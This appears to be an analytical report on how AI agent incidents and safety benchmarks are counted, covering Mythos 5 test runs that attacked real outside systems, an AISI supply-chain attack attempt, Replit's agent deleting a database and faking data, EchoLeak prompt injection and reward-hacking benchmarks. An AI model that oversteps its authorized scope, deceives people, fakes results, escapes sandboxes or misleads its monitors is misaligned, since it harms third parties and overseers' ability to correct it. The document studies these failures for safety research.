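The larger search is more useful for judging whether Anthropic missed other serious incidents, but an agent's reasoning can mislead an AI system that reviews it. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's statements that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. The larger search used a different procedure and did find the Mythos 5 run, but Anthropic already knew about that case.

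"No others of similar or worse severity" also does not rule out milder cases. In October, Anthropic disclosed several more cases from its evaluations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police while practicing tasks on random web pages.

An analyst estimating how readily these models leave their scope would want to count only runs where the internet was open, the permitted route had failed, and the agent still had time to look elsewhere. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking its proper target before it found the real company. If the testers had stopped the run at action 1,800, they would have recorded an ordinary failure.

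### How replaying an incident produces a rate

Anthropic could not recover that denominator from its records, so it created new runs. It used two methods, which answer different questions.

In resampling, researchers cut the transcript of an incident at a chosen point, often just before a harmful action. They leave the text unchanged or change one detail, such as a company's name. The model then continues from that point many times. If a continuation lasts more than one turn, another Claude model simulates the tools' responses. An AI grader decides whether the harmful action occurred in each continuation, and the rate is the share of continuations in which it did.

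Such a rate depends on everything that the model did before the cut. As a product:

probability of the action in a fresh run = probability of reaching this point × probability of the action from this point

Resampling estimates only the last factor. A model could attack in 80% of continuations from a certain point and still almost never attack overall, if it rarely reached that point. The equation also leaves out other ways of arriving at the same action.

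The method works better for comparing versions of the same transcript, because they share a history. For example, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read. When one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, it stopped in 55%, and when three turns did, it stopped in 40%. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, meaning a model's recent activity can outweigh an instruction it has just received.

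The result still depends on what the grader looks for. Anthropic twice resampled Mythos 5 from the point where it committed to publishing the package. In one experiment, the model went ahead on the next turn in about 77% of replays. In the other, it was graded on whether it acted outside its sandbox over several turns, and it did so in about 45%. Quoting either figure as the rate at which Mythos 5 attacks would be misleading.

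Anthropic also built new scenarios and ran each model through them from the beginning. The capture-the-flag scenario copied the main features of the incidents, including a simulated internet and a task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The criterion for severely harmful actions covered faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system.

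With 150 runs, the margin of error from chance alone is about six percentage points either way. The test conditions create much more uncertainty. An AI auditor runs the scenario and tries to draw out bad behavior, so Anthropic expects a higher rate than a fixed environment would produce. Anthropic also does not know how often real work involves an impossible task or unclear permission.

Another problem is that the models were right to think the scenario was simulated. In 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it seemed to treat the whole environment as fake. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people and organizations it met as bots or actors. Calling the internet a simulation was a serious error in the original incident but correct in the test, although Anthropic still objects to a model that thinks a simulation makes aggressive actions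 acceptable.

The choice of scenario has a large effect as well. Anthropic built two others, one in which ordinary coding tasks could not be finished without probing the limits of a sandbox, and a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack:

| Scenario | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag: severely harmful action | 82% | 27% | 31% | 33% |
| Sandbox: attempted escape | 59% | 70% | 15% | 0% |
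| Hugging Face: attack carried out | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but its own chart shows the older Sonnet 4.6 doing so more often. Despite the zeros in the last row, it was possible for a model to fail that scenario. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs.

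### The model that stopped late and the one that could not stop

The environment automatically shut down the internal research model's target machine after 24 hours, which made the task impossible. The model looked for the machine elsewhere, persuaded itself that the internet was a replica, and attacked systems near the target's old address. More than 450 actions after the attacks began, it recognized a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it.

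A test for out-of-scope effects would score this run the same as a run that continued until its budget ran out. A test based only on the agent's last decision might count it as a safe stop, even though the model had already broken into another company's system. In July, Anthropic gave the stop considerable weight. It noted that its most recent model was the only one of the three to behave this way and thought this fitted a pattern of more advanced models responding better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

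Resampling suggested that the model had stopped by chance. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had backed off, the model backed off again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It never did so when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with an invented one, and always did when Anthropic wrote into the model's reasoning that the target was real.

An agent with a low chance of stopping in any short stretch may still stop eventually. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have roughly an even chance of stopping within 120 actions and a 90% chance within about 410. But if a model that continues once is likely to continue again for the same reasons, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. In either case, a record of such a run should show both that the agent stopped and what it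 had already done by then.

In the Opus 4.6 run, the model first accidentally cut off its own target. It realized that the task was impossible and used a command to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model looked for other permitted ways to reach its target, found none, and then attacked an outsider's machine. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

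A yes/no score would record only a violation. But if the first command had worked, the run would have ended safely before the model touched anyone else's system. The harness was therefore partly to blame, because it had no working exit. The model was also at fault, because being unable to end a run doesn't justify breaking into someone else's computer. In its reasoning, it never questioned whether it had permission, and it considered that the machine might be unrelated to the exercise in only 1% of passages. Anthropic is less worried by this incident than by the other three, largely because the model tried to abort.

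An experiment on the internal research model suggests that letting a model end a failed task can help, especially before it has begun to look for alternatives. Anthropic added an instruction that the model could stop without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model lost its target, the model abandoned the task within four turns every time. When the replay started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it abandoned the task within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

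Anthropic had also been developing training exercises that set the model an impossible task and reward it only for accepting that the task can't be done. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises and another without them. Staff found the second more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior, although it found no single root cause.

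### One incident, ten runs or nineteen actions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, its staff ran a cyber challenge 122 times in total across seven models. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems. Agents had been acting against real people and organizations since 25 July.

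In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people install. It proposed malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where developers share software, and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect.

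The size of the event depends on the unit:

| Unit | Count | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 1 | Not applicable | None |
| Runs with an unsanctioned action | 10 | 122 runs | 8.2% |
| Mythos 5 runs with one | 9 | 43 runs | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol runs with one | 1 | 35 runs | 2.9% |
| Runs of the other five models with one | 0 | 44 runs | 0% |
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 | Total actions not given | None |

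AISI treats all of this as a single incident and stresses that the 19 actions were not separate incidents. Most came from one sustained effort by one agent. Reviewers could also have counted the false accounts supporting one proposal as one action or several. Anthropic instead counts each scenario as a separate incident, four in total, because each had its own fictional target and victims. All four took place in exercises from the same partner that mistakenly had internet access.

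The 8% is an average over seven models, so it is a poor estimate for any one of them, and a different mix of models would have changed it. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5 and its rate had held, about 26 would have involved an unsanctioned action.

Even the 21% for Mythos 5 is an imperfect measure of the model. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so the true uncertainty is larger than a calculation that treats the 43 runs as independent would suggest. AISI had also written some prompts incorrectly, which led agents to believe that no solution existed within the scope. AISI does not say how many of the ten runs had this fault, but it does say that some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

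Anthropic and AISI also mean different things by "unsanctioned". Anthropic's models were never supposed to have internet access, whereas AISI deliberately gave its agents access, mainly so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI's account of the incident, AISI had told agents which networks they could attack and named several systems they could not, but had not told them how they were allowed to use the internet. Reaching a public website was therefore within the scope of AISI's test, but deceiving the site's users was not. A benchmark that counted every outside connection as a violation would have given AISI's agents a far worse score.

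Anthropic and AISI published follow-up analyses on 23 October that again reported the incident as a rate. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. The 83% is compatible with the 21% from the original runs because it measures how often Mythos 5 begins this attack once it is close to doing so, and most of the 43 original runs may never have got that close.

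The timing of a warning also mattered in the replays. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that an explicit warning about harm to real people, placed in the model's notes before the attack, reduced the 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real. This fits the momentum Anthropic had seen in September, when an unambiguous statement that a system was real, which researchers inserted before the upload, kept Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route. The original GitHub run ended only because it ran out of time, so nobody knows what the agent would have tried after the maintainer's final refusal.

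### Why the simulated results for GPT-6 Astra belong on a different scale

On 28 September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The targets were simulated open-source maintainers, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

Comparing this result with the July incident does not show how Astra ranks against Mythos 5. The 21% for Mythos 5 counts runs with any unsanctioned action against a real party, successful or not, while the September finding covers only simulated supply-chain attacks. In July, a human maintainer rejected the malicious code, whereas the designers of a simulation decide how easily its maintainers are persuaded. A gap between the two models' rates could therefore come from the models, the criterion or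 how the maintainers were simulated.

The opportunities also differed. AISI designed the September test to find out whether a model would attack outsiders, whereas in July an agent had to come up with that idea while working on something else. An agent in a simulation may also correctly suspect that nobody is at risk. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its 82% figure.

Rates can differ widely even when the same organization tests the same model. AISI has one figure for Sol from the July incident and another from a study that it published on 21 July, four days before the incident began, covered in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026):

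| AISI test | What counts | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluations, reported on 21 July | Attempted "cheating": an out-of-scope or prohibited action in pursuit of the task | 12.6% |
| Live internet, 25 to 28 July | Unsanctioned action against real people or organizations | 2.9% |

Neither figure is the correct rate for Sol. The higher one uses the broader criterion, which would include breaking a minor rule inside the test. The 2.9% is one run out of 35. If the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 15%, so chance alone could explain the gap.

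The comparison between Astra and earlier OpenAI models is sounder because it comes from a single evaluation. Yet OpenAI maintains that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope, based partly on its own simulation of tasks from its internal coding work. Socket reports that across 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's reviewers or monitors raised 34 flags at the third severity level or higher for Astra and 73 for Sol, or 0.6 and 1.3 per thousand tasks.

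The two tests give opposite results, and both may be accurate. Most coding tasks give an agent little reason to attack anyone, so OpenAI's test mainly measures how often a model oversteps during routine work. AISI's test checks for one serious kind of overstepping, attacks on other people's software. A company that wants a coding assistant would learn more from OpenAI's figures, but AISI's would be more useful to a laboratory about to give Astra a difficult hacking exercise.

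## A public registry of agent incidents compared with a prompt-injection benchmark

In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent and had repeatedly told it not to change anything. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit AI agent* page, the agent reportedly deleted a live production database anyway, invented test results and data, and wrongly claimed that the deletion was irreversible, which delayed the recovery. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) presented the deletion as Lemkin's claim. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive apologized.

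A month earlier, on 11 June, the security firm Aim Security had disclosed EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. Aim's researchers showed that an attacker could make Copilot leak confidential data by sending an employee one email, even if the employee never clicked on it. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an agent reads and treats as instructions. Reddy and Gujral (2025) recount in *EchoLeak* that Aim told Microsoft privately in January and that Microsoft fixed the weakness in May. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

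Reddy and Gujral still call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle. The product is real, but no victim is known. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the weakness 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both scores measure how bad an attack could be, not whether one happened.

If a list describes both events only as "incidents", a test designer can't tell that they call for different tests. To test for another Replit deletion, she would give an agent an ordinary job and access to a production database, and tell it not to change the database, with nobody trying to trick it. To test for another EchoLeak, she would need an attacker's email and some confidential files. She might also wrongly conclude that both problems have harmed customers. If she allotted tests by the number of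 incidents of each type, the allocation would partly reflect how much security researchers publish.

### How the registry codes an event

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry to keep such events separate. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' write-ups and court records, and found 602 candidates. After they merged 115 duplicates, the registry held 487 records as of 5 September 2026. Each record must have a source the curators could retrieve and a sentence quoted from it. They set aside another 52 leads that had no such source.

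The curators code the Replit deletion as realized harm and EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability, because they count a researcher's attack, even on a live product, as a demonstration unless it affects somebody.

A separate field records who acted. The agent acted in 380 records, the AI system was the target in 69, a person acted on its output in 36, and someone only elicited a response from the system in the remaining two. Of the 36 records in which a person acted on the output, 31 involved realized harm, so counting them as agent actions would exaggerate what agents did themselves.

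The curators also code how independently the agent acted during the event, regardless of the product's marketing. They class Replit's agent as semi-autonomous because, while doing a job the user had given it, it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one. They class Copilot as an assistant in EchoLeak because it read the email during a conversation the user had started.

### Why the share of realized harm depends on how events become public

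The last of the main fields records how an event came to light:

| Route to the public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild (an observed attack, attempt or misuse) | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure (no attacker) | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure (a weakness or threat reported in a product) | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Of the registry's 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realized harm. The share is 89% for the first two routes (179 of 202 records) and 2% for the last two (5 of 285), so the overall share depends mostly on how many records of each kind the registry holds. If researchers published another 285 disclosures and demonstrations with the same share of harm, the overall share would drop to 24% (189 of 772) even if no agent had become safer.

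The five exceptions show why the curators need both fields. One research demonstration, for example, counts as realized harm because attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented.

Only five of the 92 records without an attacker involve no realized harm. These are near misses like the Replit case, and surely far more occur than are recorded, since few people report a blocked attempt. But researchers have good reason to publish a successful attack that harmed no one, which helps explain why demonstrations make up so much of the registry.

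The same imbalance can create a false pattern. Kumar and colleagues looked at the 336 records in which the agent that acted was a generative system, one built on a model that produces text or other content. Harm was realized in 8% of the records on assistants and 54% of those on fully autonomous agents. Most of this difference disappears when the records supplied by researchers are separated from the rest. Researchers supplied 76 of the 83 assistant records but only 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous agents. Among the remaining records, which came from the field or had no attacker, harm was realized in six of seven for assistants (86%) and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous agents (91%). Autonomy may well increase risk, but these records can't show it, and seven assistant records are too few for a precise comparison.

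### Mapping InjecAgent onto the registry

Kumar and colleagues then used the registry's fields to check which kinds of event the prompt-injection benchmark InjecAgent covers. Every test in *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines a user's request with an attacker's instruction. For example, a user might ask for reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews contains an instruction to book an appointment. The 17 requests and 62 attacker instructions make 1,054 combinations.

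The test begins when the agent receives the planted text. If the instruction is to do direct harm, such as transferring money, the attack succeeds if the agent's next action is to call the harmful tool. If the instruction is to steal data, the agent has to retrieve the data and then send it to the attacker, with GPT-4 simulating the tool's reply between the two steps. Zhan and colleagues read these actions from the agent's output, so no access control can block them. In effect, they count each out-of-scope attempt as a completed action. Their main success rate excludes invalid responses, such as badly formatted ones.

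To compare these tests with the registry, Kumar and colleagues first asked what sort of product each of the 17 request tools resembles. The registry has twelve "surfaces", which are the types of system involved in an event. They include coding agents, browser agents, consumer chatbots and systems of several agents. Each tool appears in 62 tests, so the number of tools behind each surface follows from the number of tests:

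| Surface | Request tools | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise assistant | 7 | 434 |
| Browser agent | 7 | 434 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 186 |
| Nine other surfaces | 0 | 0 |

In all 1,054 InjecAgent tests, the trigger for failure is an attacker's instruction hidden in something the agent reads. The 92 safety failures in the registry involve no attacker, so none of the tests correspond to them.

The count of three surfaces is debatable. Assigning one tool to a different surface would move 62 tests, and classifying tests by the software InjecAgent actually uses, a generic agent framework, would put them all on one surface. The result about attackers doesn't depend on how surfaces are assigned, because every InjecAgent test includes an attacker. It is also more informative than the surface count. Replit's product belongs to the coding-agent surface, where InjecAgent has 186 tests, but none of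 them tests whether an agent deletes a database when nobody is attacking it. EchoLeak is closer to what InjecAgent tests.

For a comparison with InjecAgent, 38 is a fairer figure than 92. The agent itself acted in 82 of these records, but Kumar and colleagues' breakdown by autonomy shows that only 38 of the 82 involve generative systems. The other 44 concern autonomous machines, such as vehicles, that don't run on generative models, and no test of language-model agents could be expected to cover them. Harm occurred in 34 of the 38 cases, so the gap remains, but it is less than half the size that the figure of 92 suggests.

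### What the gap says about risk

The mapping shows that a good InjecAgent score is no evidence that an agent will behave well when nobody attacks it. It doesn't show how often agents fail with or without an attack, because the registry doesn't record the total number of agent runs. InjecAgent can still be a good test of prompt injection, and some other benchmarks do cover failures that don't involve an attacker. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that six of 40 benchmarks mainly test pressures arising inside the agent.

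Other evidence suggests that the missing cases matter in practice. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) compared 547 GitHub problem reports about coding agents with research papers. The three most frequent failures were violated constraints, destructive operations and bypassed authorization, which made up most of the reports but hardly appeared in the papers. The reports can't show how often agents fail, because the total number of agent runs is unknown. But many come from people using the tools, so they depend less on what security researchers choose to study.

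*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds 96 reported incidents as tests. Each test normally has a matched control, a copy that lacks only the hazard blamed in the report. In the test based on the Replit deletion, the agent has to fix a bug during a code freeze, and running the project's test suite wipes the production database. In the control, the test suite uses a temporary database. Current models wiped the production data in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions.

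The "half" figure applies only to projects where a routine check reaches the production database, and most presumably don't work that way. The software around the model may also matter. When the researchers ran the same test in two shipped products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, the agents asked for permission and deleted nothing in six sessions. But six sessions are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate, and one of the two underlying models hadn't deleted anything in the researchers' own setup either.

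Wang, Alam and colleagues could not reproduce EchoLeak with any model they tried, even after they revised the test and added older models. Microsoft had confirmed the original vulnerability by fixing it, so this result doesn't cast doubt on the finding. A rebuilt test can lack some detail of the product, or newer models may recognize the attack.

Across all their tests, each of the five main models did harm more often in the cases without an attacker than in the prompt-injection cases. The difference was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did no harm in 138 prompt-injection sessions but did harm in 26% of sessions without an attacker. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were almost equal, at 28% with prompt injection and 29% without an attacker. Sonnet's result illustrates the gap in InjecAgent, because a developer who tested the model only for prompt injection would have seen a perfect score.

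### The crosswalk to OWASP's risk categories

The registry also maps its records onto the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of risks that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, published in December 2025. Such a crosswalk lets a security team that organizes its tests by OWASP category look up real events of the same kind. Kumar and colleagues set a minimum level of evidence for each category. Four of the ten show how the categories relate to the question of attackers:

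| OWASP category | Evidence the registry requires | Does it require an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An attacker's content redirects what the agent does | Yes |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its privileges | No |
| Cascading failures | A fault spreads across agents, sessions or workflows | No |
| Rogue agents | The agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its function or authorized scope | No |

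By these rules, EchoLeak and every InjecAgent test fit the first category. The Replit deletion could fit the second or the fourth, depending on whether one emphasizes the agent's access or its orders not to use it. The curators can give a record several codes, but they list one as the main code. They assigned 964 codes to 451 records, an average of 2.14 per record. The other 36 records, mostly about the perception and planning of physical machines, fall outside OWASP's scope.

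A benchmark could have tests in the second and fourth categories and still have none like the Replit deletion, because an attacker can also cause tool misuse and the registry's rule for rogue agents includes agents that an adversary operates. A designer therefore has to check the registry's field for attackers as well as the OWASP code. Adding up the codes wouldn't show how common each risk is relative to the others, because one event can have several codes.

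Every record within OWASP's scope has at least one OWASP code, but that doesn't establish that the codes are accurate. The codes for 175 records came entirely from rules applied to other fields. If the curators misjudged who supplied the trigger in one of these records, its OWASP code could be wrong for the same reason.

### How far the registry's labels can be trusted

One curator made or settled all the original labels. A second person then checked every record, but could see the curator's labels. This kind of check can catch careless mistakes, but a reviewer who sees a plausible label is likely to accept it, so nobody knows how often two people labeling the records separately would have agreed.

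Independent coding is feasible for this kind of material. For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two people separately coded 139 incidents from other databases. Their agreement on types of failure ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kumar and colleagues, however, flagged 113 records in which it was debatable who had acted. Depending on how those records are labeled, realized harm could account for 27% to 42% of the records where the agent acted, compared with 33% under the published labels. The main contrast between field events and demonstrations is much too large for errors of this size to remove.

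The underlying reports may also be wrong, since a quotation proves only that a source made a claim. Wang, Alam and colleagues compared the 253 incidents in their own catalogue with the most detailed sources available and had to correct 76 of them, usually a number, date or model name. Two conflicted with their sources. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error. The registry's error rate may differ from that catalogue's.

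The registry's largest source is one website, embracethered.com, which accounts for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted. None of the 75 involve realized harm. Excluding them raises the share of records in this group that involve realized harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. One researcher's decision to start or stop publishing could therefore change this share noticeably.

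For 390 of the 487 records, or 80%, the sources don't report how any safeguards performed. No record in the registry includes the level of access the agent's tools had. An analyst therefore can't use the registry to estimate a boundary yield, or to find out whether human approval prevents more harm than restricted logins.

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. A finding that existing tests miss a whole class of failures could help sell new tests, and the team already uses the registry to generate test scenarios. But anyone can check the central finding against InjecAgent's published design, and Kumar and colleagues repeatedly warn against using the records to estimate risk. The registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, is less careful. It says researchers can use the registry to measure trends, and that a claim about what causes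 most agent incidents in the wild "is a query, not an opinion". A query can only count the incidents that somebody disclosed and the curators found, though the same page acknowledges that the counts depend on who publishes.

### Two databases with six incidents in common

Two public databases of AI incidents have few agent incidents in common, which suggests that public records do not capture most such incidents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another public collection, as both stood in June 2026, for incidents with "agent" in the title. They found 16 in the AI Incident Database and 20 in AIAAIC, including six that appeared in both. Together the lists contain 30 different incidents, of which 20% are in both databases, and anyone who used only one database would have missed at least a third of the 30.

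Their wider search, which also used product names and tags, returned 979 records from the two databases. They found only 29 duplicates among these records, but they may have missed some because editors can describe the same event in quite different words.

The databases also differ in what they accept. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), AIAAIC includes controversies as well as incidents, whereas the AI Incident Database requires harm or near harm. A third collection, the OECD's monitor, gathers its events from clusters of news articles. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents there when the AI Incident Database had 1,460.

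The overlap between the two databases can't reliably show, even roughly, how many incidents both missed. If the two lists were independent samples of the same population, the method biologists use to estimate animal numbers by catching, marking and releasing them would give a total of about 20 × 16 / 6, or 53 incidents. But both databases rely on press coverage, so a famous event is likely to enter both, which makes the estimate too low. Their different admission rules have the opposite effect.

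Two databases may describe the damage from the same event differently. The AI Incident Database's summary of the Replit deletion mentions a delayed recovery, while OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss" in explaining why the event qualifies. The registry's yes/no field for realized harm would be the same in either case, so a designer couldn't use it to determine whether the customer lost the data temporarily or permanently.

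Catalogues can also differ widely on how much harm involves an attacker. Of the 81 registry records in which a generative agent acted and harm occurred, 34 (42%) had no attacker. Wang, Alam and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of 72 incidents (86%) that caused harm in the wild. They count attack campaigns described in threat reports separately and start in 2025, while the registry's "in the wild" class includes such campaigns and its records go back to 2022. A designer who used these shares to divide her tests between attacks and ordinary hazards would get a different split from each catalogue.

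## What different agent benchmarks count as a failure

Agent-safety benchmarks disagree with each other at least as much as incident databases do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, by Li, Fung and colleagues, compares 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 along six axes:

- where the pressure to misbehave comes from (the user, an attacker, the task's incentives, other agents or the agent's own tendencies)
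- how realistic the environment is
- which tools and powers the agent has
- whether fixed rules, a model or a human does the scoring
- whether the testers judge a single action, a whole run, a pattern over many runs or an underlying disposition
- whether the benchmark also measures useful work

Two benchmarks can differ on every axis and still both report a percentage of unsafe runs. The last axis matters because 24 of the 40 benchmarks measure only unsafe behavior, and an agent could do well on those by refusing everything.

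### How far the rankings diverge

Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four of these benchmarks. In AgentHarm, a user asks for something harmful. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target and makes it tempting to break legal, ethical or safety rules to reach it. Four of the models show how much the results can vary (higher is less safe):

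| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Grok 4.20 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 4% | 6% | 74% | not completed |
| AgentDojo | 100% | 100% | 40% | 92% |
| InjecAgent | 0% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| ODCV-Bench | 24% | 12% | 67% | 16% |

Li and colleagues measured agreement across the models with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and would average 0.25 for four random rankings. They got 0.10, which they consider consistent with the benchmarks measuring independent dimensions of safety.

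That is weak evidence for independence. W covers only the 11 models that completed all four benchmarks. On InjecAgent, ten of those 11 scored zero and Grok failed one test in 50, so InjecAgent hardly ranks them. The samples are also small, so GPT-5.4's 4% on AgentHarm is compatible with a true rate from 1% to 13%, which overlaps with the ranges for most of the other models.

The AgentDojo results are also odd because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 apparently followed the attacker's instructions every time in AgentDojo and never in InjecAgent. Li and colleagues explain the 100% by saying that highly capable models follow all instructions, including planted ones, but this doesn't explain why the same models resisted every attack in InjecAgent. They calculated the attack success rate as one minus AgentDojo's security score, so if a higher score actually means more successful attacks, their ranking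 would be reversed. Their check that models rank similarly across AgentDojo's workspaces would not reveal this mistake.

There is no direct evidence that they made it, but the conclusion depends heavily on this one benchmark. Recalculating W from the published rates, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19. Reversing the AgentDojo ranking raises W to about 0.56, which would be moderate agreement.

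Leaving AgentDojo aside, Llama 4 Maverick was by far the worst of the twelve models on InjecAgent but the second best on ODCV-Bench. A buyer who saw only one of these results could easily misjudge how the model did on the other benchmark.

### Effects and blocked actions

One strict definition of failure counts only what an agent changed. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that an agent has lost control if it takes an unauthorized action and nothing prevents the resulting change, so a blocked attempt doesn't count.

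The researchers tested five models in simulated workplaces, on tasks such as sorting email or moving a dataset. Every task had a permitted solution. They varied whether the agent was under pressure, whether it could still see the limits on its authority, and whether the environment offered a working way to exceed those limits. To hide the limits, they replaced the agent's history with a summary that described its progress but left out the prohibitions. Agent software often writes such summaries when a long job produces more text than the model can handle at once.

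Pressure made relatively little difference. Combining the runs with and without it leaves four conditions of 300 runs each:

| | No unauthorized action available | Unauthorized action available |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can see its limits | 0% | 9.33% |
| Summary omits the limits | 0% | 55% |

The two zeros say little about the agents, because an environment that offers no forbidden action can't produce a forbidden effect.

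The agents could no longer see the rules they broke, so the 55% is not a rate of disobedience either. In one task from a later experiment, the agent was supposed to prepare to restore an earlier version of a production system, then wait for the release owner's approval. The summary kept the goal but left out the need for approval, and the agent went ahead. An incident report might well say that the agent exceeded its authority, but the software that wrote the summary would need fixing first.

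In that experiment, which used ten new kinds of task, agents broke the limits in 62% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none of 250 runs when the limits stayed visible. Missing limits can't be the only cause, because agents in the original study broke limits they could see in 28 of 300 runs.

Boundary-Bench records when security settings block an agent's actions. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 pairings of a model and a harness for the benchmark, on 89 ordinary coding tasks under increasingly strict settings. Under the strictest settings, an agent could reach only approved websites, could write to only a few folders and had no administrator rights. Of the 2,051 runs with complete records, 675 (33%) had at least one blocked action.

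The agents made these seemingly out-of-scope attempts without having been told about the restrictions. An agent found out about a restriction only when a command failed. Trying to download a library from a site that turns out to be blocked is normal for a programmer, and it would be unfair to put it in the same category as ignoring an explicit order.

The share of runs with a blocked action also depended strongly on the task. It was 14% on tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the restrictions, 52% where the agent needed a different solution, and 68% on the seven tasks that the restrictions had made impossible. Network refusals look more dominant when counted by action than by run. Refused connections made up 90.5% of all blocked actions, largely because agents kept retrying them, but 500 runs included a refused connection and 283 included a refused use of administrator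 rights.

### Two ways to fail an impossible task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures reward hacking by altering the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. If a function should return 2, the altered test might require 3. The agent is told to put the instructions first, so an honest solution fails. Any pass shows that the agent cheated, so the ideal score is 0%.

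GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set, but on only 9% when the researchers let it end the run by flagging a faulty task for a human. The same option cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. These models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Still, the drops suggest that an evaluation without a safe way to stop can make a model look much more inclined to cheat. On a simpler set of tasks, changing the prompt from loose to strict instructions also cut GPT-5's rate, from 92% to 1%.

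*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also uses impossible tasks, but counts a milder kind of failure. Its method, FeasiGen, takes tasks that three leading models can solve and removes the tools that all the successful runs relied on. This produced 1,036 infeasible tasks. An agent has to decide before it starts whether the task is feasible, and it fails if it chooses to continue.

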